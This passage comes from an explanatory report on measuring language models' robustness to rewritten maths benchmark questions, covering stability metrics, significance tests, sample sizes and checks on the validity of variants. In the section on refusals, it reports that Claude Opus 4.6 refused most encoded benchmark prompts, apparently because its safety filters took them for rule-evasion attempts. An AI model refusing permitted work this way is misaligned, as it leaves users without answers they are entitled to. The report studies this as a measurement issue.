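where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and d is the share of the character sequence that differs from the original. If a model solves a variant with d = 0.1 and fails one with d = 0.4, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.1/0.5 = 20%. The *collapse point* is the first level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's own score on the originals.

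The table gives the stability of four models as a percentage, with any collapse point in brackets. The first row is ordinary accuracy on the original questions. Only o4-mini is labelled a reasoning model in the study.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 (level 2) |
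| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 (level 1) | 72.9 |
| Non-essential background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 (level 3) | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 (level 5) | 74.0 (level 5) | 69.2 (level 2) | 56.1 (level 4) |

No model collapsed on paraphrases, but GPT-4o mini had trouble with added text and Phi-4-mini with typos. A single overall gap would have hidden this difference. All four models collapsed on the seventh kind of test, in which the questions have no answer and the model should point this out. That test measures a different ability, so its results should not be averaged with the others.

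The share of changed characters is a crude guide to difficulty because new line breaks and symbols can alter much of a text without affecting the problem, while a single new digit can require a different method. The collapse point is where the relative gap reaches −20%, so it raises the same question of scale. The error rate of o4-mini can rise nearly elevenfold, from 2% to almost 22%, before the model collapses, while Phi-4-mini's can rise only from 28% to 42%.

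### Choosing a measure

When a study publishes both accuracies, rather than only the gap, readers can calculate whichever basic measure they need. The table shows which questions each measure is best for answering.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many more questions out of 100 will the model get wrong after rewriting? | Gap in percentage points |
| What share of its original score does the model lose? | Relative gap |
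| How many times as many mistakes does it make? | Change in error rate |
| Did rewriting add more difficulty for one model than for another with a different starting score? | Odds ratio, if the variants are sound |
| Does the model do better on variants than others of the same original accuracy? | Effective robustness, if there are enough comparable models |
| Can a user rely on it however a question is worded? | Worst-case accuracy, next to the same number of attempts at the original |
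| Does the wording change its answers, right or wrong? | Consistency, next to repeats of the same wording |
| How much change can it withstand, and of what kind? | Stability and collapse point for each kind of change |

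## Telling a gap from chance

In ThinkBench, Huang and colleagues report a relative gap of −24.8% for GPT-4o on AIME 2024, which is a difference of one question out of 30. Other gaps they report for this exam are also a single question. DeepSeek-V3's −9.3% is a drop from 11 correct answers to 10, and o1-mini's 5.8% improvement is a rise from 17 to 18. A model can gain or lose one question because it happened to generate a different word halfway through a solution.

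Some results for newer models are no firmer. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite competition problems to make them harder for other models. On the rewritten AIME 2024, Grok-4 fell from 100% to 96.67%, which is one question, and GPT-5 from 93.33% to 86.67%, which is two. Twelve of the 23 models lost two questions or fewer. However, 19 models lost at least one question and none gained any, which would be unlikely if rewriting had no effect. Together, the results can be stronger evidence of an effect than any single model's result, but models often fail the same questions, so these aren't 19 independent cases.

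### Variation between runs

The simplest source of chance is the randomness in how a model chooses its words. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured it by running nine small reasoning models 20 times on the same questions, changing only the *seed*, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, where the standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of one run from the average. In their final comparison of a larger group of models, the standard deviations are mostly between 3 and 6 points on AIME 2024, with a maximum of 8.9, and mostly below 2 points on a set of 500 problems from MATH.

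One of the nine, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If it took the same exam twice, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2 = 6.8 points, or about two questions. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of one or two questions between this model's scores on originals and variants. Averaging ten runs on each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.1 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

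They also found that some published gains were no larger than this variation. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, but repeated runs showed no significant improvement over the starting model. Scores also varied with hardware. One model's average on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, so researchers should run originals and variants on the same system with the same settings.

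Ten runs on 30 questions produce 300 answers, but they still cover only 30 questions, and another 30 of the same kind might have given a different gap. Turning off random word choice makes a model's answers more repeatable, but the model may still fail a particular variant because of how it happens to be worded.

### Why pairing helps

Questions differ greatly in difficulty, so two unrelated sets can produce different scores even if neither has leaked. Pairing removes much of this variation because each variant contains nearly the same problem as its original. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs as follows:

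| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 165 | 15 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 15 |

It solves 180 originals (90%) and 170 variants (85%), a gap of −5 points. In 180 of the pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so these pairs do not contribute to the gap. The other 20 are *discordant pairs*, in which the model answers exactly one version correctly. It solves only the original in 15 of them and only the variant in 5.

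*McNemar's test* uses only the discordant pairs. If rewriting made no difference, each of them would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test calculates how often 20 tosses would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.04.$$

Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* when this probability, the *p-value*, is below 0.05. An ordinary test of two percentages, which treats the 200 originals and 200 variants as unrelated questions, gives p ≈ 0.13 for the same scores. The gap is 5 points in both tests. Its *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2.2 points with pairing and 3.3 without. The 95% confidence interval is −9.3 to −0.7 points with pairing and −11.5 to +1.5 without.

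McNemar's test also sets a minimum size for a significant gap on very small benchmarks. Five losses and no gains give p = 0.06, while six losses and no gains give p = 0.03. In a single run on AIME 2024, a model must therefore lose at least six more questions than it gains, or 20 percentage points, to reach that minimum. Only two models in *RIDE* fell that far on AIME 2024. Llama 2 70B dropped from eight correct answers to one, and Llama 4 Scout dropped from nine to one.

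Li and colleagues applied McNemar's test to a set of problems with superficial changes and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. They conclude that the drop came from the models' lack of robustness rather than a change in difficulty. The test can rule out chance, but it cannot separate these two causes, because variants slightly harder than the originals would also produce more losses than gains.

When a study publishes only total scores, readers can't count the discordant pairs and have to use the unpaired test. That test is usually too conservative, but it still detects large gaps. On AIME-500, DeepSeek-R1 got 52 fewer questions right when they were rewritten with new scenarios, and GPT-4o got 37 fewer. The unpaired p-values are about 0.000001 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.006 for GPT-4o.

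### How many pairs a study needs

A gap that is not significant may still be real. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, the approximate number of pairs they need is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}\right)^2}{g^2},$$

where g is the gap and d is the share of discordant pairs. For a gap of 5 points with 10% discordant pairs, g = 0.05 and d = 0.10, so n is about 312. The example with 200 pairs had only about a 60% chance of detecting such a gap.

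The next table shows the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, in percentage points.

| Number of pairs | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (as in GSM-Symbolic) | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 500 (AIME-500) | 4.0 | 5.6 |

If 10% of pairs were discordant, the 30 questions of AIME 2024 would produce about three discordant pairs, too few for a significant result. Many of the gaps reported for strong models are smaller than those in the table, so a study of 100 or 200 questions would often be too small to detect them.

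The share of discordant pairs can also be much higher than 20%. It was about 29% for GPT-5-mini on the logic problems with distractors, and at that rate, detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 920 pairs. Detecting the same gap takes more pairs when a model's answers change more often in both directions.

### Many variants of one template

Researchers can generate as many variants as they like from a template, but those variants are not independent evidence. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions, for example, are 50 variants of each of 100 items. A model that cannot solve one problem about telephone charges will probably fail most problems from the same template. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested Gemma 2 27B on the originals and all the variants. For 56 of the 100 templates, the model answered all 51 versions correctly or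 all 51 incorrectly.

A standard formula gives the cost of this overlap. If each template has m variants, and the results on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth as much as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions, where N is the total number. With N = 5,000, m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, that is only about 196. Drawing more variants also does nothing for the other half of the comparison, which still consists of 100 originals.

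One remedy is a *clustered bootstrap*. A program draws 100 templates at random from the 100 in the study, with repeats allowed, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each template's original and variants together, calculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps. Drawing individual questions instead would make the interval far too narrow.

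Another remedy is a *mixed model*, a regression that estimates how easy each template is along with the effect of rewriting:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta v_{ij} + u_i.$$

Here p is the probability of a correct answer to question j from template i, v is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is the template's effect, positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones. The coefficient β measures the effect of rewriting and is zero if there is none. The odds of a correct answer to a variant are e^β times the odds for an original from the same template.

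This odds ratio is usually further from 1 than the one calculated from total scores. When Długosz and colleagues tested Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, it solved 60.0% of the originals and 39.7% of the variants, an odds ratio of 0.44. Their mixed model gives 0.23. Many templates are so easy or so hard for Phi-2 that even a large change in the odds hardly affects its accuracy on them, which brings the ratio from total scores closer to 1. The two kinds of odds ratio are therefore not directly comparable.

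### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The choice of test led to an argument about the best-known study of this kind, by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They plotted each model's scores on 50 tests of 100 variants and marked its score on the original questions. By their count, the original score lay on the high side for 21 of 25 models, often more than one standard deviation from the centre. They suggested that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data. In an appendix to the revised paper, they support the comparison with a one-sample t-test, which checks whether the average of the 50 scores differs from the original score. They report significant differences for the great majority of models, but not for Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o.

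This test treats the original score as an exact value, although it comes from only 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B scored 87 on the originals and an average of 79.1 on the variants, with a standard deviation of 2.99 between tests. The size of the 7.9-point drop relative to chance depends on how one treats the 87:

| Treatment of the original score | Standard error (points) | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
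| An exact value (one-sample t-test) | 0.4 | 19 |
| A score on 100 unrelated questions | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| One more test from the same templates | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A result is significant at about two standard errors. The last row is the fairest comparison of the three, because the originals and each of the 50 tests contain one question from every template. It still depends on the original numbers being as hard as the new ones.

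Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the study's distance of one standard deviation is no substitute for a proper test. They compared each model's two accuracies with Fisher's exact test, which treats the questions as unrelated, and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2 did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

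Ivanova and colleagues' test was probably too cautious, because they had no results for individual questions and could not use the pairing. They noticed that scores on the 50 tests varied less than their calculation predicted, and attributed this to the shared templates. Two of their four significant results are also doubtful, because Gemma 7B's published score on the variants seems to contain the same copying error as Llama 3 8B's. When Długosz and colleagues later tested these models, Gemma 7B dropped 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

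Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a trend across models. Since versions of the same model are not independent, they chose one from each of seven families and applied the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the gaps by size and compares the ranks of the drops with those of the gains. It gave p = 0.047 for the largest model in each family and p = 0.078 for the smallest, which they call weak evidence of a decline. The test could not have given much stronger evidence with seven models, since the p-value would have been 0.016 even if all seven had dropped. The same tests found a clear decline on the questions with distractors, where all 25 models did significantly worse.

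They also dispute Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation that scores vary more on longer questions because these are harder to match to familiar ones. If a model has probability p of solving each of N questions, the variance of the number it solves is Np(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. The scores will therefore spread out as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, whatever the reason for the fall.

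Mirzadeh and colleagues reply, also in an appendix, that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They compare a model to a pupil who can do all primary-school problems and no secondary-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil scores exactly ten every time, so treating each answer as a coin toss with a 50% chance of success would be misleading. Similarly, they argue that when only the names in a question change, a true reasoner should always get the same result as on the original, whether right or wrong. They show that Gemma 2 9B does not behave like this.

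They are right that a model's chance of success differs from question to question. That is a good reason to pair the questions or use a mixed model, but it does not justify treating the original score as exact. Their standard for a true reasoner also concerns consistency rather than a gap in scores.

Długosz and colleagues could use the pairing because they ran 20 of the open models again and kept every answer. For each one, they fitted the mixed model described above to 2,000 bootstrap samples of templates. With the original prompt, the effect of rewriting was significant for 8 of the 20. But 20 tests can be expected to give about one false positive even if rewriting has no effect, so they also applied the *Holm correction*, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. After this correction, only Phi-2's result remained significant.

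They conclude that the effect is much less common than the original study implied, but their figures are also consistent with a modest decline in most of the 20 small models they tested. Accuracy fell for 19 of the models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, which a study with 100 originals will often miss. Larger numbers in the variants may explain part of the decline. The prompt also mattered, since five of the eight significant effects disappeared under all four other prompts the researchers tried. They did not test o1-mini or o1-preview, the only reasoning models in the original study, so their results do not show whether reasoning models differ from the rest.

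### Comparing the gaps of two models

Długosz and colleagues found almost equal drops for Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version, at 7.6 and 7.1 points, with odds ratios of 0.49 and 0.48. Only the first drop was statistically significant (p = 0.026 versus p = 0.078), because the estimate for the Instruct version was slightly less certain. This difference in significance doesn't show that the Instruct version is more robust.

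The same thing can happen between a reasoning and a non-reasoning model. In the example with 200 pairs, the gap for a model that lost 15 questions and gained 5 had a p-value of 0.04. For a model that lost 14 and gained 6, the p-value would be 0.12. Only the first gap is significant, yet the two differ by just one percentage point. A significant gap for one model and a non-significant gap for another therefore do not show that the models' gaps differ.

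To find out whether they do, researchers have to test the difference between the gaps directly. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction*, because the effect of rewriting depends on the model. In a mixed model, it takes one additional term:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta v + \gamma r + \theta\,v r + u_i,$$

where r is 0 for the non-reasoning model and 1 for the reasoning model. The effect of rewriting is β for the non-reasoning model and β + θ for the reasoning model, so the question is whether θ differs from zero.

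A simpler version uses percentage points. For each pair, a model scores −1 if it answers only the original correctly, +1 if it answers only the rewritten question correctly, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one model's score from the other's and averaging over all the pairs gives the difference between their gaps, and a bootstrap over the original items gives its confidence interval. Both models should answer the same variants, so that an unusually hard variant is likely to lower both scores and have little effect on the difference.

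An interaction test needs more data than a test of one gap because chance affects both gaps. If their errors are independent and equally large, the difference between the gaps has twice the variance of a single gap. This difference is also usually smaller than either gap. With 10% discordant pairs, 312 pairs were enough to detect a gap of 5 points. If the non-reasoning model loses 5 points and the reasoning model loses 2.5, detecting the difference with the same power takes about 2,500 pairs, far more than the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

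The result can also depend on the scale. When AIME-500 questions received new scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.0% to 81.6% and DeepSeek-V3 from 52.8% to 43.8%. R1's drop is 1.4 percentage points larger than V3's, with a standard error of about 3.8, so there is no sign of an interaction (p ≈ 0.7). On the log-odds scale of the mixed model, R1's drop is 0.95 and V3's is 0.36. The difference of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.24 (p ≈ 0.01), which would make R1, the reasoning model, significantly less robust. These rough calculations use total scores and ignore both the pairing and any faulty variants, but they show why researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

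A claim about reasoning models in general needs a large enough sample of models as well as questions, and ThinkBench tests only five reasoning models. A mixed-effects regression can account for this by letting both accuracy and the effect of rewriting vary from model to model. The confidence interval for the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models then depends partly on the number of models, and adding questions cannot make up for having so few.

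## Checking that the rewritten question is valid and equally hard

A significance test can show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause may still lie in the rewritten questions. Suppose a model solves the problem about James's letters and fails a variant. The variant could have tripped it up in three ways that have nothing to do with memory:

- The variant could be ambiguous or wrong. If it mentions that one page of each letter is half empty, a reader may wonder whether to count that page.
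- The variant could be harder. With 17-page letters to 23 friends, the method is the same but the multiplication is easier to get wrong.
- The variant could add a second task. If the text runs backwards, the model has to decode it before it can start on the problem.

A model that had never seen the original could lose accuracy for any of these reasons.

### Distractors that may be relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation", by adding distractors to their GSM-Symbolic templates. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation.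 o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid a year earlier.

The table compares accuracy (%) on the ordinary variants with accuracy on variants that contain a distractor.

| Model | No distractor | Distractor | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 92.7 | 77.4 | −15.3 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.5 | 66.0 | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | −31.8 |
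| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | −37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | −58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | −62.7 |

On all four scales for comparing gaps, o1-preview was much more robust than GPT-4o, while o1-mini was only slightly more robust. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, perhaps because similar sentences in their training data required subtraction. When they gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the distractor, the examples made little difference to some models but considerably improved others. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 did no better with eight solved questions from GSM-NoOp, in which the solutions ignored the distractors.

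But a model could also use a distractor because it interpreted the question differently. School problems seldom mention a quantity that pupils should ignore. In a third example, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Giving bread away doesn't change what it cost, but a reader could reasonably think the donation was meant to affect the answer.

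### The distractor test with audited questions

In March 2026, researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to find out how much of the drop came from ambiguity. Because Apple had never released the GSM-NoOp questions, they took 1,000 questions from GSM-Symbolic and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a distractor for each, using the three published examples as a guide. Accuracy on the 945 usable questions fell about as much as in the original study.

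Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then labelled each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. The researchers kept only the 117 questions (12.4%) whose distractors GPT-5.5 labelled irrelevant.

| Kept | Removed |
|---|---|
| A discount applies only to larger orders than the one in the question | Three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points, not three |
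| Luis took unpaid leave in February, but the question is about a later month | The same item cost €12 last month |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The same bags held 8 kg each last season |

The remark about the baskets can change the number of points, so a model that used it might be marked wrong for a correct answer. On the 117 questions that remained, the three models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. If the original distractors were similar, most of the accuracy that models lost in 2024 may have come from statements that a careful reader might also have used.

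Nobody outside Apple can check whether they were similar, and the matching drop on the unaudited questions is only indirect evidence. The two auditors also often disagreed. Claude kept 36% of the distractors, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models' drops were still close to zero with either auditor's selection. A set of 117 questions is large enough to rule out a 30-point loss but too small to reliably detect a 5-point loss.

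The audit may also have removed too much. A distractor that confuses one language model may look relevant to another, so the auditors could have kept mainly distractors that models find easy to ignore. Most people would probably still count a small kiwi as a kiwi, but the researchers consider it reasonable for a model to act on a similar remark about small apricots. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain why Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 continued to use distractors after seeing eight solutions that ignored them.

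A distractor also makes a question longer and usually adds a number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these effects from the distractor's meaning. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new distractors for the GSM-Symbolic templates, and the researchers paired each with a filler clause that uses the same number but suggests no calculation. In the kiwi question, for example, the filler might be that Oliver lives at number five. When models wrote out their steps, filler with a number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, about half as much as the distractors did, so the extra number caused some errors by itself. Filler without digits had no detectable effect, so the extra length seems to have been harmless.

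### Larger numbers

Changing the numbers can also make a variant harder when there is no distractor. In one GSM8K problem, a collection of 62 toys has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls, so the answer is 14 balls. In the GSM-Symbolic template for this problem, the total is between 100 and 500 and the number of balls is between 85 and 200, so the template can never produce the original question, as Ivanova and colleagues point out. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked that the original numbers met each template's conditions, but evidently not that they fell within its ranges.

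To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues gave two small models plain additions and recorded how accuracy depended on the size of the numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, they found approximately

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 3.95 - 0.26D - 0.02C,$$

where p is the probability of a correct sum, D is the total number of digits in the two numbers and C is how many times a digit must be carried. By this formula, the model adds two 2-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time and two 3-digit numbers about 92% of the time.

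The toy problem takes three calculations. With the template's ranges, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for smaller ranges that include the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it was only 0.8 points. These are estimates for a single template, and others may have ranges closer to the original numbers.

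GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-medium added and subtracted numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also extracted the calculations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They concluded that arithmetic is unlikely to explain large drops in accuracy, such as the one on questions with two extra clauses.

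That is a fair conclusion about the large drops, but small differences in arithmetic accuracy add up over several steps. If a solution takes four calculations and all must be right, 98.9% accuracy per calculation gives 95.7% for the whole solution, while 98.3% gives 93.4%, a difference of 2.3 points. Gemma 2 9B lost 7.9 points on GSM-Symbolic, so arithmetic could account for a little under a third of its drop.

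Długosz and colleagues measured the effect on all the questions. They compared the whole numbers in the originals and variants and found that those in the variants were significantly larger. They then gave each question a score for the size of its numbers,

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n,$$

where the sum runs over all whole numbers written in digits. An extra digit in any number raises γ by about 1. The original toy problem has a γ of 5.1, and a variant with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total has a γ of 7.4. Mistral 7B Instruct made an arithmetic mistake on this variant, adding the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148. But it failed because it then subtracted the total of 238 from this sum, instead of the reverse. It got −80 and declared that the problem contained an error.

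When Długosz and colleagues added number size (γ) to their mixed model, each extra unit of γ multiplied Phi-2's odds of a correct answer by 0.76. The larger numbers in the toy variant would therefore cut its odds roughly in half. Eight models had done significantly worse before correction for multiple tests. After adjusting for number size, the decline was no longer significant for four of them. But their adjusted odds ratios were still between 0.49 and 0.66, so larger numbers probably explain only part of the decline.

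Another test supports the arithmetic explanation. When the models wrote short Python programs for a computer to run, number size no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models. All eight are open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so larger numbers should affect them less. A strong reasoning model could therefore look more robust than a small non-reasoning model even if both always chose the right calculations.

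### Questions made harder on purpose

For *RIDE*, whose rewrites are harder by design, Li and colleagues first had 35 language models answer 2,000 mathematics problems. They then estimated the difficulty of each problem with the *Rasch model*, a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}.$$

Here θ is the tested model's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. The researchers then trained a *ranker*, a small neural network that predicts from the text which of two problems is harder. It scored about 72% on a measure where guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

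Next, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to rewrite questions. It earned one reward when the ranker rated the new version as harder and another when GPT-5-mini judged it correct. In one evaluation after this training, GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of Qwen3-8B's rewritten questions correct. For the final benchmarks, the researchers used GPT-5 to remove faulty questions and had people with at least a bachelor's degree check the answers.

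One of their examples, from a training set made by the same method, shows how much a rewrite can change a question. The original asks how many times someone must pick 10 marbles, with replacement, from a bag of 100 different marbles to have a 95% chance of seeing every one. The reference answer is 76, which is correct if each marble goes back before the next one comes out. In the rewrite, all ten come out together, which alone would lower the answer to 72. The rewrite also raises the required chance to 99% and prescribes two approximations, which lead to the reference answer of 93. The exact answer is 88, so a model that solves the problem exactly instead of using the prescribed method is marked wrong.

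On the rewritten competition problems, models lost an average of 21.73% of their original scores. Li and colleagues argue that greater difficulty is not the only reason. They identified questions with only *surface* changes (new wording, new numbers or added distractors) and assumed that these were no harder for people. Models still did significantly worse on them. They then divided these questions into three levels by how well ten models had done on the originals. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated from their published accuracies.

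| Original question | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on rewrites (%) | Change (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0 | 68.6 | −11.4 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 68.6 | 55.7 | −12.9 | 0.58 |
| Hard | 62.5 | 43.8 | −18.8 | 0.47 |

Li and colleagues argue that if difficulty caused the drops, their size would vary considerably between difficulty levels. They consider the differences small, particularly between easy and medium questions, and conclude that the models are not robust.

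The Rasch model predicts much the same pattern if the rewrites are simply harder. Raising the difficulty d by 0.6 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, however hard the original question was, and the three odds ratios are fairly close to this. Some surface changes probably do make questions harder, since distractors can make a question ambiguous and larger numbers can cause arithmetic errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measure difficulty for models, not people. But they count a question as harder when models fail it more often, so their measure cannot separate difficulty from a lack of robustness.

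*RIDE* also provides little evidence on whether reasoning helps. With its thinking mode on, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered 28 of the 30 original AIME questions and 25 of the rewritten ones, and it solved all 40 questions from the American Mathematics Competitions in both versions. With thinking off, it got one fewer right on the rewritten version of each set.

### Questions in code

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took the opposite approach and left the mathematics untouched. They encoded the questions of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in 13 ways, which fall into four groups:

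- New terms or extra words, such as "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or opposites that the question defines, so that "most" means "least".
- Two problems mixed together by line, word or character, of which the model must solve only the first.
- Sentences or words in reverse order, or words spelled backwards, so that "James writes" becomes "semaJ setirw".
- Text arranged in a grid, for instance down the first column, up the second and so on.

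The prompt explains the encoding where necessary and tells the model to recover the original text before solving the problem. Programs confirmed that every encoding could be reversed exactly. The researchers tested eight reasoning models, with 8 or 16 attempts at each question.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking version) | 47% |
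| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Golikov and colleagues claim that the encodings keep the difficulty constant, because they preserve all the information and a person with pen and paper could easily reverse them. The mathematics is equally hard, but the whole task is harder, because someone who had to copy several hundred characters out of a grid would need extra time and might make a mistake.

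Decoding may be harder still for a language model, which reads text in tokens that often contain several characters. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns. The problems and answers were the same, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Asking each model only to write out the decoded question would show how often it misread the grid.

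The researchers also ran a test without any decoding, in which they put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. All the open models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to the earlier reasoning still taking some of the model's attention. If so, a long decoding stage could lower accuracy on the mathematics even when the model decodes the question perfectly.

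### Refusals and unfinished answers

Most of Claude Opus 4.6's 52% drop came from refusals. The model refused the great majority of prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules. Refusals can create a large gap without any change in reasoning ability. If a model solves 90% of the originals, refuses half the variants and solves 90% of the rest, its score falls to 45%.

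A refusal still matters to someone who needs an answer, but researchers should report it separately. Scoring only the questions a model answers only partly solves the problem, because the model may refuse some encodings more often than others. It is fairer to compare models on the encodings they all attempted.

Cut-off answers raise a similar problem. In the tests with encoded questions, each model could write up to about 32,000 tokens, and an answer that reached this limit counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, and got none of these questions right. Many of its answers were probably unfinished, since the average was so close to the limit. The limit is less likely to explain Qwen3-30B's failure on text in columns, where its answers averaged only 13,000 tokens.

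Token limits matter particularly when researchers compare reasoning and non-reasoning models. A reasoning model already writes more, so a rewritten question that requires extra work is more likely to push it over the limit. Its score can then fall even if it would have answered correctly with a higher limit.

Small models can also fail to produce a usable answer when the format changes. When Długosz and colleagues changed the style of the worked examples in their prompts, Llama 3 8B often returned nothing. They suggest that following an unfamiliar format while solving the problem was too much for the model.

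### A procedure for checking variants

Researchers can find most of these faults before they interpret a gap:

1. **Solve every variant independently.** At least two solvers should work out the answer without seeing the reference answer or the original question. If they disagree with the reference answer or with each other, a person should examine the variant. This would probably have exposed the faulty problem about first editions in MathRobust-LV.

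2. **Look for other readings.** People should decide whether a reader could reasonably interpret the question differently, and they should do so before seeing any model's results. If language models do some of this work, as in ThinkBench, at least one should come from a different family than the model that wrote the variants. Reviewers may disagree as often as Claude and GPT-5.5 did, so researchers should publish the level of agreement and the results for each reviewer's selection.

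3. **Match the numbers and the length.** The range for each number should include the original value, and the calculations should involve about as many digits as before. If a variant contains a distractor, a second version with neutral filler of the same length and with the same number can show how much the distractor's meaning matters. Letting models use a calculator or write code reduces the effect of arithmetic.

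4. **Separate wrong answers from missing ones.** Originals and variants need the same instructions and a token limit high enough for models to finish. Refusals, unfinished answers and answers in an unreadable format each need their own count.

5. **Measure difficulty on solvers that have not seen the originals.** These can be people, as in the timed test for GSM1k, or models whose training ended before the originals appeared. For AIME 2025, a model trained only on data from before 2025 would qualify, apart from the few problems that were already online in a similar form. The solvers must be good enough to answer a fair share of the questions, or their scores will be too low to reveal a difference.

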